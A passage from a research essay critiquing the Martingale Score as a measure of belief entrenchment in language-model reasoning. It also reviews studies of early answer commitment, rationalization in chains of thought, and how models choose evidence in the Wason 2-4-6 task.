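The authors concede that they did not demonstrate the link in paper review. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth, and cite a NeurIPS 2021 experiment in which two committees' decisions on the same papers correlated at only 0.58. This is a plausible reason for a weak correlation, but forecasting is still the only domain where a test against outcomes has supported the score. The highest chain-of-thought scores come from r/ChangeMyView, where there are no outcomes to test against.

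The forecasting questions were also hard for these models. Their Brier scores were near 0.25, about the score from always giving a probability of 0.5, and at that level of accuracy extra confidence tends to make the score worse. On questions where a model's first forecast is much less confident than its knowledge justifies, the same slope might accompany better forecasts.

He and colleagues also report that beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average, though the prior-conforming prompt removed this gain. They measure closeness by the absolute difference between the belief and the outcome, which rewards overconfidence. In the earlier example of a model that raised five beliefs from 0.8 to 0.95 without learning anything, the average difference fell from 0.32 to 0.23, although the Brier score got worse. By this measure, a model that became more confident for no reason would move closer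 to the truth on average as long as it leaned the right way more often than not. The result is therefore compatible with entrenchment and is weak evidence that the reasoning helped.

### Hedged openings

A model may start with less confidence than its knowledge warrants and drop that caution as it reasons. This could produce a positive slope even without bias.

Some forecasting systems seem to hedge. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages several forecasts from language models and then pushes the result toward 0 or 1, which significantly improved its Brier score. The largest gains came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, where the system leaned the right way but too weakly.

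*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a similar correction and found the opposite. Its version raises the odds to the power √3:

odds after = (odds before)^√3

The correction raises the odds of a 0.7 forecast from 2.33 to about 4.34, a probability of 0.81, and leaves a 0.5 forecast unchanged. It slightly worsened the Brier score of that paper's forecasts, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Those forecasts were much more accurate than a constant 0.5, but they showed no general hedging toward 0.5 for the correction to remove.

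This adjustment is useful for judging the Martingale Score because it involves no reasoning. It moves beliefs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.08, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.92, which gives a slope of 0.42, higher than any single-step score in the experiments of He and colleagues. Someone who saw only the slope would diagnose severe entrenchment, whether the adjustment had made the forecasts better or worse.

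The hedged-opening account explains the forecasting results poorly. If the models were removing hedges, the setups with the steepest slopes should have had the best Brier scores, but they tended to have the worst. A model that forecasts about as well as a coin toss also has little hidden knowledge to reveal. On r/ChangeMyView there are no outcomes to score against, so the account remains possible there.

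Another test, which doesn't require outcomes, is to measure the slope separately at each step. An initial hedge should produce a steep slope in the first step or two and a slope near zero afterwards, while a continuing bias should produce a positive slope at every step. He et al. pool the steps, so their published scores don't distinguish these patterns.

### Slopes without a lean

Whether beliefs moved in the direction they already leaned depends on the intercept β₀ as well as the slope. With an intercept of 0.05 and a slope of 0.1, a belief of 0.2 changes by 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.07 and rises to 0.27, so a model that leaned toward "no" moves toward "yes". Every belief between 0 and 1 would rise under this line, the higher ones by more. The Martingale Score would be 0.1, close to the average on r/ChangeMyView, even though every belief below 0.5 moved against its lean.

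The score can also miss entrenchment. If a model's initial beliefs on three questions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and each falls by 0.05, the slope is zero even though all three beliefs moved further toward "no". This could happen in a set of questions about unlikely events.

Noor and Yang prove that in their model of an agent who doubts its sources, every violation of the martingale property takes one of three forms, only one of which reinforces the prior. The degree of doubt affects the size of the violation but not its form. A test for entrenchment should therefore identify the form of a violation as well as detect it.

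He and colleagues report slopes without intercepts in their main results. They also plot updates against priors and take the difference between the left and right sides of the plots as a sign of entrenchment. They could easily add the average movement away from 0.5, which is positive only if beliefs tend to move in the direction they lean.

### Whose belief does the score measure?

The judge, GPT-4o, gives ratings that mix its own view of the question with the confidence that the text conveys. The first item in the list of steps is deliberately blank, to collect GPT-4o's initial belief before it has considered any of the reasoning. The first "prior" in each chain is therefore GPT-4o's own guess about the question, not a belief that the tested model expressed.

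A positive score may therefore measure how persuasive the text is to a judge that already leans towards the same conclusion. Suppose GPT-4o, the judge, first gives an event a probability of 0.6, and the tested model then writes several good reasons to expect it. These reasons are new to the judge, so it may be right to raise its rating to 0.75. If the two models share much of their background knowledge, the text will often agree with the judge's first estimate, and the judge's updates will tend to move in the direction of its priors.

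The strange results for paper review may have a similar source. The only three negative scores with chains of thought occurred there, all under the prior-conforming prompt, which should have increased entrenchment. Two were large and significant, at −0.086 for GPT-4o and −0.149 for DeepSeek V3. One possible reason is that the prompt makes the model defend its own view, while the regression uses the judge's. If a model argued for acceptance of nearly every paper, the judge's rating would rise most where it had started low, and the slope would become negative.

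He and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of this objection. They study expressed belief, and if a chain of thought makes readers unjustifiably sure of what they already suspected, it is harmful whatever happened inside the model. But evidence of that harm would concern the text's effect on readers, while the paper's claim is about how the model updates its beliefs.

They also consider it highly unlikely that judge bias explains the results, because other judge models and two human raters agreed with GPT-4o. The agreement was fairly strong, but it was about levels of belief, and the Martingale Score depends on small changes in belief. Two judges can agree that one event is likely and another unlikely while disagreeing about whether the third paragraph of an argument should raise or lower the probability. A better check would correlate the judges' updates, or compare scores computed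 separately from each judge's ratings. The human raters supplied 195 and 173 ratings, which is probably too few for such a check.

The judge also receives the whole chain at once. It is told to rate each step using only that step and the ones before it, but the conclusion is already in its context. If the conclusion influences the early ratings even a little, those ratings will help predict the direction of later updates, and a rational chain will appear entrenched. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25 for the true priors and 0.10 for the updates. If each prior rating shifts a tenth of the way toward the next belief, the slope rises from zero to about 0.014, which is more than a third of the average forecasting score. Showing the judge one step at a time would remove the problem.

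### Random error in the priors

Ratings also contain random error, which biases the slope downwards. Suppose a model's expressed belief is 0.60 both before and after a step, but the judge rates the first at 0.65 and the second at 0.60. The data then show a high prior followed by a fall. If the judge had rated the first belief at 0.55, they would show a low prior followed by a rise. An error in the first rating shifts the measured update by the same amount in the opposite direction, so a model that never changes its belief appears to drift back toward the middle.

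Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, work out the size of this effect. If the errors have variance σ² and are independent from one rating to the next, the estimated slope approaches

[Cov(true update, true prior) − σ²] / [Var(true prior) + σ²]

For a rational agent the covariance is zero, so the slope is negative. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for the true priors and 0.05 for the rating errors, the slope is −0.0025 / 0.065, or about −0.038. An error of five percentage points could therefore hide an entrenchment effect as large as the one in forecasting. Under the same assumptions, an observed slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.08.

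Akke and colleagues correct for this by using the belief from one step earlier:

corrected score = Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

The error in bₜ₋₁ does not affect the update from bₜ to bₜ₊₁, so on average it cancels out. In a test on a simulated Bayesian agent whose beliefs had been blurred with random noise, the ordinary Martingale Score was −0.035, which would wrongly suggest that the agent overreacted to evidence. The corrected score was 0.002, with a 95% interval that included zero. According to the paper, Claude Opus 4.8 first spotted the bias during a search for bugs in the code, although the fix it proposed was incomplete.

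This objection helps the case for entrenchment because it suggests that the original scores may be too low, though it is hard to estimate by how much. In the original experiment, the judge gave all the ratings for a chain in one response, so its errors probably carried over from step to step. An error that stays the same across steps cancels out of the update, so its main effect is to shrink the slope toward zero.

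### Steps that belong to the same chain

Pooling steps from the same chain also makes statistical significance harder to judge. A single chain contributes several updates, about five or six judging by the number of ratings per problem. He et al. describe ordinary t-tests, and their proof assumes errors of constant variance. They do not mention grouping the errors by question, the usual remedy when observations come in clusters.

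Clustering would matter little for a rational agent, whose successive updates are uncorrelated. But a chain of reasoning that moves steadily toward one conclusion produces several updates in the same direction, and these are not separate pieces of evidence. If six updates share a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error could be about 40% larger than the ordinary one, and a result with p = 0.05 would have p of roughly 0.17 instead. Some of the weaker results might no longer be significant after this correction. The general pattern would probably hold, because the scores were positive in nearly every setup, but the setups are not independent either, since they share a judge and a small number of question sources.

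The other difficulty affects the slope itself. A model might start every question with a belief of 0.5, then move to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on half the questions and to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on the other half as it reasons. The opening belief doesn't favour either side, but after the first step, beliefs above 0.5 always rise and beliefs below it always fall. A regression over all six updates gives a slope of 0.6.

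The martingale property fails here, since anyone who saw the belief reach 0.6 could predict that it would reach 0.8, but this may only be because written arguments take several paragraphs to set out. A model that settled on its answer early and then gave its reasons one by one would look the same as a model whose own reasoning pushed it toward that answer. Reporting a second score that uses only the first and last beliefs in each chain would address this problem. He et al. define the prior and posterior in roughly this way when they introduce the terms, but the scores in their main results are per step.

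### Later studies and other measures

Akke and colleagues also applied the score to newer models, in a setting where evidence keeps arriving. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 choose chemistry and biology experiments. In one task, a reaction could use any combination of 4 bases, 12 ligands, 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures. The model chose five combinations per round for ten rounds and saw the measured results after each round. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning and estimated how strongly the model believed that each ingredient belonged to the best combination.

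The corrected scores were negative at every step. The models abandoned their earlier views too easily, and their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. This happened whether the prompt used the real chemical names, replaced them with generic labels, or disguised the task as a choice among words such as types of car and tree.

A second measure supported this finding. It compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they lose, which should be equal on average for a rational agent. The models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell. Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and these agreed well with the judge's estimates (correlation 0.76), which makes it less likely that emphatic wording misled the judge.

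Akke and colleagues conclude that their results rule out entrenchment in the settings they studied. They don't refute the earlier findings, which concern reasoning without new data, and they describe the two studies as complementary. But the newer study also used models that all reasoned at length, measured beliefs over many options instead of two, and used a different judge and correction. It is therefore unclear whether incoming data, better training or the method of measurement explains the change of sign. A direct replication would run the new models on the old questions with the corrected score.

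Other work also suggests that a model can violate the martingale property without entrenching its beliefs. *From Drift to Coherence* found early drift even when a model only answered the same question repeatedly.

Another approach is to compare each update with the one that Bayes' rule requires. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues elicit, in separate conversations, a model's prior, its posterior and the probability it gives to the evidence under each hypothesis. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the model's actual updates and those its own probabilities imply. It rose with scale across five families of models that had only been pre-trained. But the correlation doesn't measure whether updates are the right size, so a model whose updates were always half as large as they should be could still score a perfect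 1.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) therefore also looks at the slope of actual updates against required updates. In repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, began with a slope near 1, meaning its updates were about the right size. As the games went on, the slope fell below 1, so the model updated too little on each new observation. The Martingale Score could miss this fault completely, because if the correct updates average zero at every prior, updates half their size do too.

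These alternatives need evidence whose strength the experimenter or the model can state, which is seldom available for an opinion on r/ChangeMyView or a forecast that rests on many vague considerations. The Martingale Score has the advantage of needing neither this information nor known answers. He and colleagues suggest training models to lower their scores, but there is reason to doubt that this alone would make a model better at finding the truth. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from a project in the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, examined seven aspects of truth-seeking and found very limited transfer between them. No single intervention except system prompt design worked reliably across them.

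## Early commitment within a single chain of thought

A language model shows early commitment when its answer stops changing well before its chain of thought ends. The Martingale Score can't show when this happens because it combines steps from many chains into one slope. Researchers therefore study individual chains, either by measuring the model's answer before it reasons or by interrupting the reasoning and asking for an answer.

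Early commitment is not necessarily a fault. At least three processes can leave much the same text on the page:

- Early completion: the model has solved the problem and goes on to check or explain a result it already has.
- Rationalization: the model favours an answer before it has worked through the question, and then writes whatever supports that answer.
- Biased weighing: the model considers evidence for and against, but gives too much weight to the side it already leans towards.

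Suppose a model compares two medicines, names A as the safer one in its second paragraph, and still names A in its tenth. It may have found a decisive trial, favoured A from the start and collected reasons for it, or read two conflicting trials and discounted the one that favoured B. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by changing the trials. If the decisive trial favoured B instead, a model that had relied on the trial would switch to B, while a model that had favoured A from the start would find another reason for A. A model that discounted evidence for B would also switch, but only once that evidence was stronger than it should need to be.

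### Strong beliefs and one-sided rationales

Wan and colleagues looked for confirmation bias both in how a model writes its rationale and in how it reads an answer off that rationale. They tested three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo2-7B, none of them trained to reason at length. The procedure has four steps:

1. The experimenters take the model's option probabilities before any reasoning as its initial belief, with low entropy marking a strong one.
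2. The model writes a rationale.
3. Four other models read the rationale and vote on which option it supports.
4. The experimenters remove the sentence that states the conclusion and compute the first model's option probabilities again, with the rationale in the prompt.

If the rationale supports the option the model favoured in step 1, the reasoning has kept the initial belief. If the answer in step 4 differs from the option the rationale supports, the model has failed to follow its own reasoning.

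The main analysis covers Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. When the model's initial belief was strong, its rationales were shorter, concentrated on explaining one option and gave fewer reasons against the others. They also supported the option it initially favoured more often. In the second stage, the quality of the rationale mattered less when the belief was strong, which suggests the model was relying on its initial belief.

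Most of the loss in accuracy seems to occur while the model writes its rationale. On questions where Mistral was more confidently wrong, its overall accuracy fell steadily, but its accuracy at choosing the answer its rationale supported was much more stable. The model was mostly following rationales that supported the wrong option.

These are correlations, and easy questions could produce the same pattern. A model asked what people use to cut paper will be confident, give a short explanation, and have little reason to argue against "spoon". Wan and colleagues also average the data over groups of questions with similar entropy before computing the correlations. This reduces noise, but correlations between averages are usually stronger than correlations between individual cases, so the results don't show how well a strong belief predicts any one rationale.

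In a test that comes closer to an experiment, they gave one model a rationale written by another. They chose questions where the rationale contradicted the first model's initial answer and was sufficient to support a different one. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral followed OLMo2's rationale 83% of the time when its own belief was weak and 51% of the time when it was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 78% and 50%.

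An unbiased reader would show this pattern too, because evidence strong enough to overturn a weak belief can be too weak to overturn a strong one. The result would count against the models if their strong beliefs were often wrong, but the analysis doesn't check whether those beliefs were calibrated. Keeping a confident answer is a mistake only when the answer is wrong, and to do better the model would have to identify those cases.

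Wan and colleagues also use confirmation bias to explain why chains of thought help on some tasks but not others. The table shows accuracy without and with a chain of thought.

| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.711 → 0.690 | 0.705 → 0.742 | 0.623 → 0.766 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 0.651 → 0.653 | 0.564 → 0.631 | 0.542 → 0.643 |
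| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.804 → 0.796 | 0.721 → 0.757 | 0.666 → 0.713 |
| StrategyQA (facts and inference) | 0.594 → 0.629 | 0.642 → 0.668 | 0.572 → 0.607 |
| StrategyQA with the facts supplied | 0.734 → 0.808 | 0.760 → 0.817 | 0.712 → 0.738 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.217 → 0.343 | 0.291 → 0.480 | 0.244 → 0.528 |

They rank the tasks by how much room each leaves for confirmation bias, from CommonsenseQA (most) to AQuA (least), and say Mistral's gains strictly follow this ranking. That isn't quite right, since Mistral gained slightly on SocialIQA but lost slightly on PIQA, even though they rank PIQA as less vulnerable. OLMo2 fits the ranking much worse, gaining 0.143 on CommonsenseQA, supposedly the most vulnerable task, and only 0.035 on StrategyQA. They attribute this to OLMo2's weaker initial beliefs, which is possible, but OLMo2 also started lower and had more room to improve.

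A simpler explanation for the algebra result is that the models could hardly do the calculations without writing them down. Without reasoning, they scored between 0.217 and 0.291 on AQuA, where guessing among the five options gives 0.20. Mistral's loss on CommonsenseQA is about 26 questions out of 1,221, and some of that may be chance. I would treat the link between task type and confirmation bias as a hypothesis, since the table doesn't contradict it outright but doesn't strongly support it either.

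### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

Probabilities for the answer options show which answer a model would give if it had to answer at once, but not whether that answer then influences the reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied this question using the activations of five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of questions with two possible answers.

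The researchers recorded the model's activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. A new question's score is how closely its activations point along that direction. If the answer depended entirely on the reasoning still to come, the score would predict it no better than chance.

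The measure of success is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, where 0.5 is chance. It was at least 0.988 for every model on questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most overall on logical deduction, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. The models seem to have some answers available immediately and to work out others as they write.

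Cox and colleagues then added the direction to the activations at every token of the response. This changed the model's answer more often than adding a random direction of the same size did, and the rationales changed with it. In one case, the model had correctly called a sentence about sport implausible. When pushed towards "yes", it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

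The Messi example is a clear case of rationalization, but the experimenters imposed the answer. They also kept steering the model until it had finished, so the steering may have acted directly on the final answer as well as on the reasoning. When they repeated the test on a reasoning model, steering in either the chosen direction or the random one changed few answers.

The early answers were also easier to overturn than the word "commitment" suggests. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. But when they substituted a chain containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the task where the probe was almost perfect. It seems the early answer usually survived because the model's own reasoning did not contradict it.

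Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The usual first answer, to walk, is wrong because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Thinking mode hardly helped. An apparent improvement in a first experiment with a limit of 1,024 tokens vanished at 4,096 tokens, because the lower limit had cut many runs off before they reached an answer.

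To look for the model's answer before the model gave it, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Jo asked the oracle whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". It answered "walk" for 17% of activations from unrelated text. For activations from just before the recommendation, it answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including 5 of the 6 in which the model then recommended driving.

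This does not show commitment before reasoning, despite the paper's title. At the start of the response, the oracle answered "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended with "walk", and the later increase was not statistically significant. The runs that ended with "drive" suggest a leaning that the model could still overcome. The oracle is also fragile. When asked an open question about the coming answer, it identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 runs, even when the activations came from the words of the answer itself. Jo calls these results preliminary.

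The car-wash error may not involve rationalization. In one run, the reasoning mentioned where the car was parked and then went back to walking speed and weather. The model may never have connected the car's location with the question, in which case it had no contrary evidence to argue away.

### The commitment boundary

When a model can't answer a problem immediately, its answer has to become fixed somewhere along the chain. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located this point in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, using competition mathematics problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

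They used forced answering after every sentence of each chain. Let pᵢ be the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest increase:

i* = the i that maximizes pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If the confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.25, 0.22, 0.90 and 0.92 after each of the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, even if the model writes twenty more.

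Confidence usually rose suddenly. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every chain, although the later text still contained doubts and rechecks of the result.

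Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers before it.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the model still had a correct derivation to read when the later numbers were wrong. When the experimenters corrupted the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so no correct copy remained. A better control would corrupt the early part and leave the rest in place. Altering half of the numbers in the later text also changed 28% of the answers, so that text had some influence. Scalena and colleagues warn that the later text may have uses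 that a forced answer doesn't reveal, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

Their choice of chains matters more for the question of bias. They dropped every chain where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every chain where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The remaining chains mostly show successful problem-solving. If a model finds the solution midway through a chain and then checks it, that is early completion. Its main drawback is wasted text, though reasoning past a correct answer can sometimes do harm.

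The part before the boundary doesn't look like rationalization either. In many of its solutions to mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b first settled confidently on a different answer, then abandoned it instead of defending it. Those chains were 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for the ones that went straight to the final answer.

Boppana and colleagues found that early commitment depends heavily on question difficulty. A probe or a forced answer identified the model's final answer earlier than a reader of the text could, but mainly on MMLU, which mostly tests recall. On GPQA-Diamond's harder science questions, the probe and the reader improved at similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between those rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

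Scalena and colleagues report instead that model family matters more than task difficulty. The two papers may disagree partly because Scalena and colleagues dropped the questions that a model can answer immediately, which removed many of the easy cases that Boppana and colleagues found striking.

The two papers also give different impressions of a model's expressions of self-doubt. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realizations almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large change of belief, but got inconsistent results on whether the phrases and the change coincided. Such phrases are therefore some evidence that the model was really uncertain at some point in the chain, but poor evidence that it was still uncertain when it wrote them.

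### The finite-answer theory of commitment

Forced answering interrupts the model, and the interruption might itself push the model towards an answer. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid generating a new answer. They score a fixed set of possible answers at each token of the original response. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the logarithm of the odds:

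δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Each probability covers the accepted wordings of that verdict. At a δ of 0, the two answers are equally likely, and at a δ of 2, "yes" gets 88% of their combined probability.

The commitment time is the earliest token at which the eventual answer leads by at least 2 and after which it keeps the lead until the verdict appears. The lead time is the number of tokens between commitment and the verdict. Both are known only in hindsight, because the leading answer might still change before the verdict.

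Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on simple arithmetic. In the basic task, the model had to determine whether the sum of four numbers was even, using a five-line template: two partial sums, the total, the parity and the verdict. Across this task and three variants, the average lead time ranged from 17 to 31 tokens.

The template suggests a more ordinary explanation than a decision made well in advance. In the basic task the median lead was 10 tokens, roughly the length of the parity line and the label of the verdict line. In a typical run, the model may therefore have settled on its verdict when it finished the addition. The parity line also reveals the answer, though the software counts only the verdict. The leading answer changed about four times on average before the verdict appeared, which is hard to reconcile with an answer fixed from the start.

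The measure follows the model's eventual answer whether or not that answer is correct. In a variant that asked which of two sums was larger, the model got 84% of the questions right. In eight of the runs it got wrong, it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens early. Zhang and colleagues say that a positive lead does not prove that the later text is rationalization. When they tried to change δ by steering the activations, it moved only slightly and no final answers changed.

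### Wrong options that settle by mid-chain

Early commitment matters most when the answer is wrong. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, had answered wrongly. They scored every option after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning, and counted the wrong answer as settled from the first of these points at which it took the lead and kept it. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong answer had settled by the midpoint.

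Pan and colleagues call this premature commitment, but the figure needs a comparison with correct answers. If correct options settle by the midpoint more often than wrong ones, early settling is a good sign, and if they do so less often, it is a warning. Beliefs before any reasoning were also weak, with the correct option only slightly ahead on average, at 0.285 against 0.268 for the wrong one. After a quarter of the chain, the wrong option led by a similar margin, and it then kept its lead. At least on average, the mistake arose during the reasoning rather than from an initial belief, and later steps did not correct it.

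To test how the model used the image as evidence, Pan and colleagues replaced it with a blank, blurred or unrelated picture, kept the text the same, and measured how much each option's score depended on the original. By the end of the chain, the original image added 0.074 to the score of the correct option and only 0.015 to that of the wrong one, but the wrong option still scored higher.

On its own, this result could come from studying only errors. Even a reader who weighs everything correctly is sometimes misled, and in those cases the evidence for the right answer will look neglected. A second experiment is more convincing because it covers all the questions. It left the reasoning unchanged but shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image while the model wrote its final answer. Depending on the benchmark, this corrected 7 to 18% of the wrong answers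 and made 1 to 3% of the right ones wrong. The model had apparently been giving the image too little weight, which is a bias towards the text. Showing a bias towards the favoured answer would require evidence that the model gave the image less weight specifically when it disagreed with the text.

There is also causal evidence that committing early to a wrong path can keep a model from reaching the right answer. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) gave models partly completed grid puzzles. When they inserted a premature commitment to a wrong path, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on two types of puzzle. Prompts that encouraged planning and backtracking brought no meaningful improvement. The drop shows that models often fail to recover from such a mistake, but not why. They may not notice it, or the text already written may bias what they write next, as in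 the hypothesis lock-in model discussed below.

### Telling the three processes apart

None of these measurements can detect all three processes, and some detect only a precondition for one of them.

| Measurement | Early completion | Rationalization | Biased weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strength compared with the rationale (Wan and colleagues) | No | Suggestive, if rationales are one-sided | Suggestive, if confident models ignore good rationales |
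| Answer read from activations before reasoning (Cox and colleagues, Jo) | Only for answers available at once | Shows an early leaning, not its effect | No |
| Steering towards an answer (Cox and colleagues) | No | Yes, for an imposed answer | No |
| Forced answers after each sentence (Scalena and colleagues) | Yes, if the answer is correct | Not without changing the evidence | No |
| Log-odds at each token (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, if the answer is correct | Not without changing the evidence | Not without changing the evidence |
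| Option scores with the image replaced (Pan and colleagues) | No | No | Partly, as neglect of one source |

Experimenters could use the log-odds measure to distinguish biased weighing from a large lead by inserting evidence of known strength into a chain before and after the commitment time. New evidence that the model accepts as three times as likely under "yes" as under "no" should raise δ by log 3, or about 1.1, and equally strong evidence for "no" should lower it by 1.1. If a model leaned towards "yes" and its δ moved by 1.1 for supporting evidence but only 0.4 for opposing evidence, the model would be weighing evidence with a bias. If δ moved by 1.1 in both directions and the model still kept its answer, the answer would have had a large lead.

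## How models seek and weigh evidence against what they believe

Evidence can correct a wrong belief only if the model comes across it and gives it enough weight. In most of the studies of single chains, the model could not look for evidence. A model that runs experiments or searches the web decides what it will see next. If it looks only where it expects to find support for what it believes, a wrong belief can survive even if the model updates correctly on everything it reads.

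### Guessing the rule behind three numbers

Wason's 2-4-6 task isolates how participants choose evidence. A participant who proposes a triple of numbers learns nothing from a "yes" if every rule they are still considering predicts that answer.

Jhaveri and colleagues turned the task into a game for language models. One of their starting triples, 97-67-37, fits four of their hidden rules: all the numbers are prime, the numbers never increase, all are positive, and at least one is prime. Suppose a model considers these four rules equally likely and guesses "all prime". The table compares three tests it could propose.

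| Test | Fits the guess? | Rules that predict "yes" | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89-67-13 | Yes | All four | 0 bits |
| 13-67-89 | Yes | All except "never increase" | 0.81 bits |
| 90-60-30 | No | "Never increase" and "all positive" | 1 bit |

One bit is the information gained from a question with two equally likely answers. The first test wastes a turn. The second also fits the guess, but a "no" would leave only the rule that the numbers never increase. The third contradicts the guess, and either answer rules out two of the four rules. A test's value depends on how the candidate rules differ on its answer, which is only partly related to whether the test fits the current guess.

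In the full game, the model gets no feedback on its guesses during the 45 rounds, and a game counts as solved if any guess is right. The evaluation used 16 hidden rules and 80 games per setup. To classify a test, a second model translates the latest guess into a short Python function, and the software runs that function on the proposed triple.

Following Wason, Jhaveri and colleagues divide the number of tests that contradict the current guess by the number that fit it. Among Wason's participants, this ratio averaged 1.79 for those who announced the correct rule on their first try and 0.24 for the others. The table below converts the ratios for language models into the share of tests that fit the guess. It covers eight models from 2024 and 2025, three of which appear in two modes.

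| Model | Thinking | Tests that fit the guess | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 74% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 87% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 88% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 73% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | No | 80% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Yes | 76% | 35% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 73% | 50% |
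| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 60% | 73% |

All the models preferred tests that fit their guess. Jhaveri and colleagues compared models and prompts within each mode and found that those with more tests contradicting the guess tended to solve more games. This correlation was stronger for thinking models.

The Qwen3 models don't fit this pattern when they switch modes. All three solved more games with thinking on, even though they proposed a larger share of fitting tests. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that thinking must have helped in some other way. It may have led to better guesses or better use of the answers.

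The link between proposing contradicting tests and solving the game is also inconsistent within individual models. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 0.85 contradicting tests for every fitting one in the games it solved and 0.56 in the games it failed. Qwen3-14B with thinking showed the reverse, with 0.13 in solved games and 0.19 in failed ones. The overall ratios mostly reflect failed games, because an unsolved game contributes all 45 tests and a solved one contributes only those before the first correct guess, typically about ten.

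### When a fitting test is a good test

Klayman and Ha's point applies here too: testing an example that fits a guess can refute the guess if it is broader than the real rule. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but keep Wason's measure, arguing that their hidden rules are generally broad.

Only some tests that fit a model's guess can show that the guess is wrong. Two of the game's hidden rules are "contains a prime" and "all prime". The game uses the whole numbers from −99 to 100, of which 25 are prime, so a random triple has about a 33% chance of fitting the first rule but only a 0.2% chance of fitting the second. If a model guesses "contains a prime" when the rule is "all prime", it can test 7-20-30, which fits its guess, and get a "no". If it guesses "all prime" when the rule is "contains a prime", it can propose triples of primes for 45 rounds and never get a "no". The published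 ratio counts both kinds of fitting test the same.

Success also varied with the type of rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 92% of games about properties such as primes, cubes and last digits, but only 40% of games about signs. Qwen3-8B with thinking solved 48% and 0%, respectively. One possible reason is that a model shown three primes immediately guesses "all prime", which is right if that is the rule but distracting if the rule is "all positive". If so, some failures occur because the model never generates the correct hypothesis, even if it refutes the wrong one.

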